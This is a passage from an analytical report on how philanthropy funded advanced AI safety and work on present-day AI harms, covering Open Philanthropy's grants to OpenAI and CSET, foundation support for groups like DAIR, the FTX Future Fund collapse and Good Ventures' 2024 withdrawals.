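Under the same rule, a funder should therefore give to other fields once a field is well funded. Suppose a grantmaker assigns a k of 5 to advanced AI safety and a k of 1 to work on present-day harms, which already receives $20 million. An extra dollar for work on present-day harms is worth 1/20, or 0.05. If advanced AI safety receives $9 million, an extra dollar there is worth 5/9, about 11 times as much. At $100 million, it is worth 5/100, also 0.05, and beyond that point the grantmaker should prefer work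 on present-day harms. In general, an extra dollar is worth the same in both areas when their budgets are proportional to their values of k.

If every donor followed this rule, large gifts to advanced AI safety would push other donors towards different causes, including present-day harms, and the displacement rate could be negative. But few donors choose between the two agendas this way. Open Philanthropy could also keep increasing its AI grants without breaking the rule if it came to believe transformative AI was closer, because k would then rise along with x.

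### Where the rule is disputed

The choice of k largely determines the result. If one cause is ten times as neglected as another, somebody who thinks the other is ten times as important will rank the two equally. For global health grants, such as money for malaria medicine, Open Philanthropy can compare estimates of the years of life saved. It has no similar estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened, so k comes from the judgment of its leaders and advisers. Campos and Schiff report that critics have called the culture of AI safety a "near-monoculture". If the advisers who help to set k mostly share one view of the future, consulting more of them will not correct a mistake they share.

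Returns may not be logarithmic either. Under the formula, an extra dollar is almost infinitely valuable in an area with almost no funding, but an area may be empty because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Some projects also achieve little until they reach a certain size. In 2016 Karnofsky could find few grants ready to make, and he said senior staff time was scarcer than money, so an extra dollar couldn't achieve much, however neglected the field was. Returns may have risen for a while afterwards, as new organisations gave donors something to fund.

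People can also disagree about how much safety funding there was. The $9 million estimate for 2017 cannot include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because a single year's instalment was $10 million. Adding that instalment would bring the total to $19 million and cut the calculated value of an extra dollar by more than half. But most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, so counting the whole instalment as safety funding would also be wrong. The field was small in 2017 either way, but this uncertainty undermines precise claims about how many times more good a dollar did there than elsewhere.

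### The main grants up to 2022

In 2016 Karnofsky had planned to support existing organisations, technical research, policy analysis and "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes that train people for the field. The largest grants went to a laboratory and a think tank:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
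| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | 5 years | Launching the centre |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Not stated | General support |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | $11 million | 5 years | University research on AI safety |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | 3 years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |

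CSET analyses emerging technologies for the American government, beginning with AI. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence services' research agency. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security policymakers often cared too much about staying ahead of other countries and too little about accidents and arms races. They hoped better advice would make governments more careful. They also worried that the centre might prompt regulation too early, and said they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

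The later grants nearly doubled the original commitment. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the August 2021 award as $38,920,000, while CSET announced an increase of $42 million. They roughly agree on the total, since the three grants add up to $101.9 million and CSET reported total funds of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By then it employed more than 50 people full-time.

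The grants to CSET also show how much the totals for advanced AI safety depend on classification. Open Philanthropy filed all three under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but CSET tracks foreign technology programmes and briefs officials, work that deals largely with existing systems. The three grants equal about 30 percent of the $336 million. An analyst who counted only research on preventing AI catastrophes would get a much lower total.

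Grants for training individuals were far smaller. Open Philanthropy paid $709,567 to extend the MATS mentoring programme (formerly SERI MATS) for up to ten mentors and their scholars. It also offered grants to people who wanted to move into the field from other careers. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but a few very large awards raised the average to $1.67 million.

Annual totals vary widely for the same reason. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's programme. In 2017 the OpenAI award alone was $30 million, and in 2019 the first CSET award was $55 million. That CSET award is larger than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement spent in 2019, so 80,000 Hours must have spread large grants over several years or left some out. In 2021 the three awards to CSET and the Berkeley centre came to about $58 million,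 although the recipients would spend the money over several years. Open Philanthropy committed about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, which leaves roughly $290 million for the years before.

Open Philanthropy was easily the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The next largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so that fund was only partly independent. Even so, AI was not Tuna and Moskovitz's main cause. Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety was about 12 percent of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. When it announced the first CSET grant, it said that it still gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

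### The argument over the OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant that OpenAI could spend as it wished and a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), he and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

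The staff expected most of the benefit to come from this influence. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would affect the outcome far more than an organisation that only studied the risks. They disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, because secrecy might be needed to prevent misuse, but they thought OpenAI had since moved closer to their view.

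Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders see the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy judge which laboratories mattered still worked for the laboratory that received the money.

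Shortly afterwards, the writer Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the grant would do harm whether or not OpenAI's research was leading towards superhuman AI. If the research was leading there, a second strong laboratory would pressure DeepMind to hurry and skip precautions, and published results would help less careful competitors. Otherwise, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on AI safety. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley centre combined.

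People in AI safety had helped to speed up AI before. According to Campos and Schiff, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. But readers who replied to Hoffman said he had exaggerated OpenAI's part in the race. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu already had large AI laboratories, and DeepMind's victory over a champion Go player had drawn far more attention to AI in Asia.

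Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI, which was already more than a year old, would have found the money anyway. They think it would probably have turned to investors before 2019 and set up its for-profit arm earlier, or its founding donors would have given more. If so, the grant may have slowed things down by letting OpenAI stay a pure non-profit longer.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a larger share of OpenAI's funding than the debate over its board seat assumed. Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reported that some people thought the seat cheap because the price was only 3 percent of OpenAI's eventual endowment. He replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Both sides based their arguments on the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but the non-profit actually raised roughly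 $135 million, of which $30 million was 22 percent. OpenAI probably spent around $32 million in 2017, since its cloud-computing bill of $7.9 million was about a quarter of its expenses. A yearly instalment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that spending.

These figures weaken one part of the defence, because founding donors who had fallen so far short of their pledges would probably not have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. Investors might more plausibly have replaced it by investing earlier, since Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019. Some critics answer that research depends on luck and that extra money pays for more attempts. If each attempt cost $1 million and had a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough, a laboratory with $105 million would have a 65 percent chance of at least one, and another $30 million would raise that chance to 74 percent. The extra money would make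 no difference if investors would have supplied the same amount anyway, and defenders say that investors often fund laboratories because of a good story and smaller successes.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky later discussed whether he regretted the grant. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal, but he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

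The benefits of the board seat are even harder to judge than the effect of the money. Supporters say Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but they have not publicly identified a decision he changed. He gave up the seat after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic, a rival in which Moskovitz also invested. Helen Toner of CSET, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, later sat on the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. The grant probably did not decide whether OpenAI succeeded. But Open Philanthropy had justified it mainly by the influence it would bring, and that influence proved weak when the board tried to remove Altman.

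Hoffman complained that OpenAI would take money from other advanced AI safety groups. He did not suggest that a smaller grant to OpenAI would have led to more funding for near-term work on discrimination or surveillance.

### What Open Philanthropy gave to work on present-day harms

In 2025 Open Philanthropy's grants database sorted awards into 14 focus areas, from farm animal welfare to the history of philanthropy. Only one, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", was specifically about AI, and it came under the heading of global catastrophic risks. There was no focus area for discrimination, surveillance or job loss caused by AI. Work on these problems may have received grants under other headings, so a total would have to be built grant by grant. But none of the largest AI awards was mainly for work on present-day harms, and the total for such work was almost certainly small beside the $336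 million.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy said it had not examined job losses closely and might do so later. The following year Karnofsky gave three reasons for putting job losses and inequality second. He expected them to develop gradually, giving people time to respond. He also thought the possible damage was less extreme than a global catastrophe, and believed these problems were somewhat less neglected. He called the decision tentative and said it could easily change.

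The argument about extremity is sound if one accepts Open Philanthropy's aim of reducing the largest risks. The other two arguments are weaker reasons to leave present-day harms to other donors. A gradual problem gives society time to respond only if somebody pays for the response, and Karnofsky offered no funding figures to show that other donors were doing enough. His account of the risks also left out discrimination by algorithms, which does not fit his description of a problem that lies mostly in the future.

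He was interested in surveillance, policing and autonomous weapons, but mainly as a possible additional benefit of working on AI. He suggested that questions about drones and surveillance could be a starting point for thinking about more powerful systems. He also believed that existing AI systems posed few risks and did significant good, so regulating them in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. Many people who work on present-day harms want existing systems regulated, so Open Philanthropy differed from them on policy as well as on which problems were largest.

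Some of Open Philanthropy's grants may still have helped groups working on near-term harms. The 2015 report noted that research on long-term risks could overlap with work on surveillance, weapons and unemployment, and be useful for those problems even if it had no effect on the distant future. But this was a side benefit, and it did not provide money for needs such as lawyers for people wrongly refused a loan.

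There is little sign that Open Philanthropy took the money for advanced AI safety from work on present-day harms. Its other large programmes were in fields such as global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, and by late 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz had given $308 million to one charity, the Malaria Consortium. If Karnofsky had decided against AI in 2016, the money would most likely have gone to causes like these or been saved for later. The displacement rate for Open Philanthropy's own grants was therefore probably close to zero. Organisations working on discrimination and surveillance had to seek funding from other foundations, whose choice between the two agendas was less predictable.

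## 2016 to 2023: Who paid for work on present-day harms

Most philanthropic money for work on present-day harms came from long-established foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and from technology fortunes other than Dustin Moskovitz's. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did not donate to the field's first large fund in 2017, and they were not among the ten foundations that announced a joint effort with the US Vice President in 2023. Technology companies and governments also paid for research.

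Totals for "ethical AI" can be misleading because they often include money for using AI to do good. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), donors who made their money in technology were more likely to support projects that emphasised AI's benefits, while other foundations tended to focus on its dangers. For example, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $148 million to help young scientists use AI in their research, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $40 million to help charities use AI and data. Neither programme was meant to investigate or prevent harm from AI, so counting them as AI ethics would inflate the total by $188 million.

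### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported racial bias in software used by American law enforcement, and false stories spread on social media before the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. A few donors responded by setting up a fund for AI ethics, which then hardly existed as a field. The fund started in January 2017 with $27 million from five donors, according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. A later evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) gives the total as $26 million and lists only four:

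- Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group of organisations, gave $10 million.
- LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million.
- The Knight Foundation gave $5 million.
- The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million.

The evaluation's list of four donors leaves out Jim Pallotta, whom the 2017 announcement had named. Those four donors give a concentration index of about 0.33, the same as three equal funders would. The index for Musk's 2015 programme at the Future of Life Institute was about 0.81, so the first big fund for work on present-day harms relied much less on one person.

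Two university centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, hosted the initiative and received most of its money. By 2022 it had awarded about $23.3 million to 39 grantees:

| Type of grant | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two hosts | 5 | $14.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Grants to organisations that the director or the hosts knew | 29 | $8.1 million | $279,000 |
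| Open competition on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million | $107,000 |

Universities received 80 percent of the initiative's funds, including the 62 percent that the hosts kept, while four advocacy groups shared 5 percent. Only 3 percent of the funds went through an open competition. The organisers wanted to decide quickly, with what they called a "Silicon Valley mindset". The Future of Life Institute's competition for Musk's money had been much more open.

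The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative funded work on what it called "near-term" uses of AI: criminal justice and public administration, the quality of online information, and people's interactions with autonomous systems such as driverless cars. Its grantees included the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of data and automation. It also helped turn a small workshop on fairness in machine learning into FAccT, now a leading AI ethics conference. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, used its grant to hire staff and raise another $25 million.

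Some of the advocacy grants had concrete results. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used its grant to hire a policy lawyer, whom it credits with helping to win seven local bans on face surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that defendants should be able to examine DNA-analysis software used as evidence against them, and a court ordered the developer to disclose its code to the defence.

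Etulain and colleagues found that ten of the 39 grantees linked specific changes in policy or company practice to their work. Seven, which received 6 percent of the money, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes. These results rely heavily on grantees' own accounts, since 25 of the 30 interviews were with grantees and only eight organisations answered the survey. The bans and the court order are public facts, but it is less certain how many would have happened without the grants. One of the better-supported claims concerns bias tests that Amazon added to a product for its cloud customers, because Amazon itself attributed the tests to research at the Oxford Internet Institute, another grantee.

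Some of the $23.3 million went to research on fake news and online propaganda. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, but people also write and share false stories without AI, so not all of this research concerned harm from AI.

### What the foundations funded themselves

The larger foundations also made their own grants, often to the same organisations. The following examples include several to the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI and facial recognition, and to Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR):

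| Recipient | Foundation | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Ford | $250,000 | 2 years from September 2019 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur | $41,000 | 6 months in 2019 |
| DAIR | Ford | $1 million | 3 years, awarded in 2021 |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1 million | 2 years, awarded in 2021 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | $500,000 | 2 years, awarded in 2023 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $1.33 million | 3 years, awarded in August 2023 |

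The Ford Foundation's grant to AI Now was core support for the institute's policy research. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the small grant to Data & Society paid for a study of whether ride-hailing companies in New York discriminated in wages and prices. MacArthur also gave Data & Society general operating support. By July 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Alfred P. Sloan and Mozilla. Buolamwini and Gebru's research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from the technology in 2020.

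The Kapor Foundation supported both DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, along with civil rights organisations such as the NAACP and Color of Change. The foundation's list of grantees gives no amounts, and a grant to a large civil rights organisation may pay for much besides work on AI. The Open Society Foundations helped to start DAIR. Mozilla supported the Algorithmic Justice League and also received money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, so adding up every grant in the field would count some dollars twice.

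Omidyar's organisations supported a wider range of work. Besides Luminate's $10 million, Omidyar Network funded groups that protect privacy, campaign for regulation or use AI for science. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy both funded EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory with a budget of under $3 million a year. EleutherAI studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains public datasets for training them. Such overlaps between the two sets of donors seem to have been rare.

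### Companies and governments

Technology companies employed their own ethics researchers, whose salaries do not appear in any total of grants. Google had an Ethical AI team, which Gebru co-led, and by 2020 the company was advertising more than 200 research papers on responsible AI. Company researchers were less free than university professors to publish what they liked. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

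Companies also sponsored the field's conferences. Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of them. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for a large technology company. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI, which was meant to bring companies and civil society together to agree on good practice. The human rights group Access Now left it in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership had changed how its member companies behaved.

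Government and company money sometimes came through the same programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon jointly sponsored $20 million of research on "fairness in AI", so counting the whole sum as either public or company funding would overstate what that source gave. The grant may have been very useful to a researcher with no other funding for work on fairness, but it also meant taking money from a company that sells the kind of system under study.

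In November 2023 the US government announced an AI Safety Institute that would both test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and write guidance on preventing algorithmic discrimination. The two agendas could therefore compete for its budget.

### How many ethics researchers took company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

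Only 33 of these 49 professors had published enough information about their funding. Nineteen of the 33 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The number rose to 32 of 33 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting.

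People often quote the 58 percent figure without mentioning the 16 professors whose funding is unknown. The true figure could be from 39 percent (19 of 49), if none of them had company grants, to 71 percent (35 of 49), if all did.

In the same study, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money, also 58 percent, as had 52 percent of all the computer scientists. Professors who wrote about ethics therefore took company money about as often as their colleagues in AI did. This gives little reason to think that companies were singling out ethicists, although common funding can still create a conflict of interest.

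Abdalla and Abdalla's study does not measure whether company money changed anyone's conclusions. It counts a small prize from years ago the same as a large current grant, and it doesn't compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors. Abdalla and Abdalla instead argue by analogy to the tobacco industry, which paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Lawsuits exposed what tobacco companies intended, but Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove technology companies have similar intentions. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the four elite universities in their sample don't represent all of academia. The sample also leaves out law and sociology departments, which employ many of the people who study AI's social effects.

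Academics who read early drafts of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper objected that peer review would protect research from the influence of funders. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that people in medicine also had peer review and did not consider it enough. This is a good reply because reviewers can find errors in a paper but can't see the studies that nobody proposed for fear of losing a sponsor. Outsiders also often need a company's permission to study its systems. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer laws that force companies to give independent researchers access, which would let universities cut their financial ties without giving up the research.

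### Timnit Gebru's institute

Gebru's case is more direct evidence of company influence than the survey of professors. She lost her job at Google in December 2020 over her paper on large language models, which many Google products use. She launched DAIR on 2 December 2021 with an initial budget of $3.7 million, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021).

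DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) named Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society as funders, and SiliconANGLE (2021) added the Rockefeller Foundation. If the $3.7 million included all of the two $1 million grants from Ford and MacArthur, those grants made up more than half of it. DAIR started as a project within the non-profit Code for Science and Society and planned to become a separate organisation later. One of its early projects used satellite images to study how South African neighbourhoods remain divided after apartheid.

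Gebru still worried about her independence when foundations funded her work. In a passage quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021), she wrote that she and her colleagues could lose their jobs if she antagonised a potential funder. She also complained that the technology leaders who had pushed out people like her controlled large-scale philanthropy, and she later became a prominent critic of funding for long-term AI safety. Her complaint about technology leaders does not apply well to her own founding donors, since Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller are independent of the technology industry. But foundations may not renew their grants, and DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting. That would make it less dependent on donors, though it could antagonise clients too.

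### The $200 million announcement in November 2023

On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for a summit on AI safety, announced a new group of ten foundations that had "collectively committed more than $200 million", according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). They were Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Open Society, Omidyar Network, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Wallace Global Fund. They would coordinate grants on five subjects: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the accountability of AI companies, and international rules.

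The ten foundations described the $200 million they announced in 2023 as existing investment, although the announcement sounded like a new fund and some accounts called it one. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) reported that the foundations said they had invested $200 million "so far" and had not yet said how much more they would give. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* likewise says that they were "already investing" this amount, and the foundations' joint press release described ongoing work that built on years of investment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023), however, listed the money among notable new grants.

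The $200 million was therefore probably mostly money that the foundations had already given or promised. They did not say how much was new, how much each had contributed or what period the total covered. Without a period, the total can't be compared with annual figures for advanced AI safety. Over two years, it would be $100 million a year, more than twice the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2023, but over ten years it would be $20 million a year, less than half of Open Philanthropy's figure.

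Some of the funding was also for purposes other than preventing present-day harm. Innovation in the public interest included using AI to improve people's quality of life, and Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* referred to steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

The coordination was more clearly new. Ford wanted to recruit more foundations and persuade others to give flexible, multiyear grants. Several of the ten later joined a larger coalition, Humanity AI.

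### How the two sets of grantees compared

An ordinary grant was about the same size in both fields. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's awards to organisations other than its hosts averaged about $246,000, close to Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant of $257,000. (The initiative's median award may have been somewhat smaller.)

Georgetown University received money from donors to both long-term and present-day work. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET there in 2019, and the Knight Foundation announced $30 million for an institute on ethical technology in 2023. Independent groups working on present-day harms received far less. DAIR's starting budget was about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

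The length of grants varied within each field. Ford usually funded its AI grantees for several years, and Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants ran for three to five. But MacArthur's small project grant to Data & Society lasted only six months, too short to fund a secure research job. Even groups with longer grants had difficulty competing with company pay, and staff who left EleutherAI for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay.

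Large donors in both fields often let grantees decide how to spend the money. Ford mostly gave general operating support, which can pay for rent and permanent staff as well as research. MacArthur's technology programme gave the same or the closest equivalent, as did Open Philanthropy in its grants to OpenAI and CSET. Restrictions on spending therefore don't explain much of the difference between the two fields.

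The groups differed more in how much they relied on one funder. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League had at least five donors each, while Open Philanthropy provided most of the support for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that warned in 2023 of a risk of extinction from AI. Applying and reporting to five donors is a heavy burden for a small staff. It also gives limited protection, because Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller supported both groups, and a shared change of priorities would hurt both at once. Still, either group could lose one donor and keep part of its budget. If the Center for AI Safety had lost Open Philanthropy's support, it would have had to replace most of its income, and the field's second-largest funder had given less than a sixth as much as Open Philanthropy.

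## 2022 to 2024: What happened to grantees when large donors failed or withdrew

In February 2022, work on advanced AI safety gained a second very wealthy donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded a new grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund. Less than nine months later, FTX was bankrupt and the fund's staff had resigned. In 2024, Good Ventures, which funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped supporting several kinds of work. Both events left grantees looking for money at short notice.

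### The FTX Future Fund

FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund reported making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June. Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling about $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. Biological risks and the effective altruism movement each received more. A later estimate based on the fund's grants database puts the AI total at about $32 million by August, which is about 70 percent of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in all of 2023.

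The fund gave out money quickly because it let other people choose the grantees. More than 100 "regrantors" each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away, and the fund typically approved their choices within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Across all causes, about two-thirds of their awards were for less than $50,000. Individuals and tiny projects could get started this way, but they were probably also the least likely to have savings if a payment failed to arrive.

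### Unpaid grants and the fear of repayment

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said the fund would probably not be able to honour many of its grant commitments. The $132 million is therefore a poor guide to how much grantees received. One doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

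Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company demand the return of payments it made in the 90 days before filing, so anyone paid after mid-August was at risk. In early February 2023, FTX told recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month. FTX did not mention the Future Fund, and none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand by then, The Deep Dive reported. But they still had to decide whether to spend money they might owe to FTX's creditors. Some also felt they ought to give it back whatever the law said.

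Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from affected FTX grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. They could apply if FTX had never paid them, or if they wanted to set aside the money they had received for creditors. Open Philanthropy did not promise to fund anyone, and it declined a suggestion that it insure grantees against repayment demands. Insurance might have cost less than replacing whole grants, although one commenter warned that it could make lawsuits more likely.

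Some of the replacement money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $753,162 to help individuals move on to other work and $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalise. These two figures are not a total, because its awards to other organisations appear elsewhere in its database.

The rescue also made grants harder to get for groups that had never taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy's resources had shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, and it now had far more applicants. It paused most new commitments in these fields, expecting the pause to last about a month, and warned that it would have to raise its standards. Other projects did not get replacement funding. Longview Philanthropy had hired two specialists in nuclear weapons policy, expecting about $10 million a year from the Future Fund, and was left with around $500,000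 to give away in 2023.

### Did groups working on present-day harms lose money?

The fund's failure probably affected few or no groups working on discrimination, surveillance or other harm from existing AI systems. None of its named grant areas covered these problems, and neither the press reports nor Open Philanthropy's notices mention an affected organisation that worked on them. Some may have been missed, because the fund put $16 million under "Other", and Open Philanthropy's emergency programme would have turned such groups away as outside its fields. But the best-known groups relied on foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

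### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast and that each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It apologised to grantees, told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and accepted that it was probably leaving good opportunities unfunded. Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

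Dustin Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger. He said he felt responsible for whatever his money supported, but he could not know every grantee and had disagreed with too many results to trust other people's choices by default. He also objected to what he saw as a willingness among "rationalists", a community concerned with reasoning and AI risk, to welcome people with fringe opinions. When some critics concluded that he was protecting his reputation, Moskovitz replied that this explanation was too narrow, because his energy, attention and political influence were also scarcer than his money.

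The cuts came to less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' giving on Open Philanthropy's advice, but some grantees lost most of their support. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion begun by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, one critic put that giving at about $600 million a year, so the cuts could have been worth up to $30 million a year.

Good Ventures' announcement did not list the areas it was leaving. Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), compiled his own list for AI:

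- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- research on questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient
- rationalist organisations, including MIRI and Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong
- programmes for secondary school students, such as Non-Trivial

Good Ventures also left work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. None of these areas concerned discrimination or surveillance by AI systems.

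### How grantees replaced the money

Todd had helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he saw many of the resulting applications. He estimated that organisations in the affected categories could now get only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund responded by giving more than $19 million in a round where it had planned to give $5 million to $15 million. Todd thought many gaps remained, including a serious shortfall at Lightcone.

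According to an account in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...*, the Navigation Fund agreed to support insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, through 2026. Rethink Priorities also raised some money for research on digital sentience, but nobody had made a long-term commitment. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

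Open Philanthropy had provided most of the Center for AI Safety's funding but was no longer funding it by December 2024. Todd gives no reason and does not list this among Good Ventures' withdrawals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million, whereas Open Philanthropy had given the centre $4 million in a single grant in 2023.

Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025 and was again willing to consider funding research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, though it would judge the policy grants case by case. Grantees that had closed or dismissed their researchers in the previous 16 months could not easily benefit.

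### The arithmetic of dependence

Consider two non-profits that each spend $100,000 a month and hold $600,000 in reserve, enough for six months. One gets 70 percent of its budget from a single donor and the other gets 40 percent. If that donor leaves and neither organisation cuts spending or finds new money, the reserves have to cover only the missing income, so they last for

months = 6 / (the donor's share of the budget)

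The table adds a third organisation with 80 percent from one donor, which Todd describes as common among groups that Good Ventures supports.

| Share from the departing donor | Income lost each month | How long reserves last | Increase needed from the other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $40,000 | 15 months | 67% |
| 70% | $70,000 | 8.6 months | 233% |
| 80% | $80,000 | 7.5 months | 400% |

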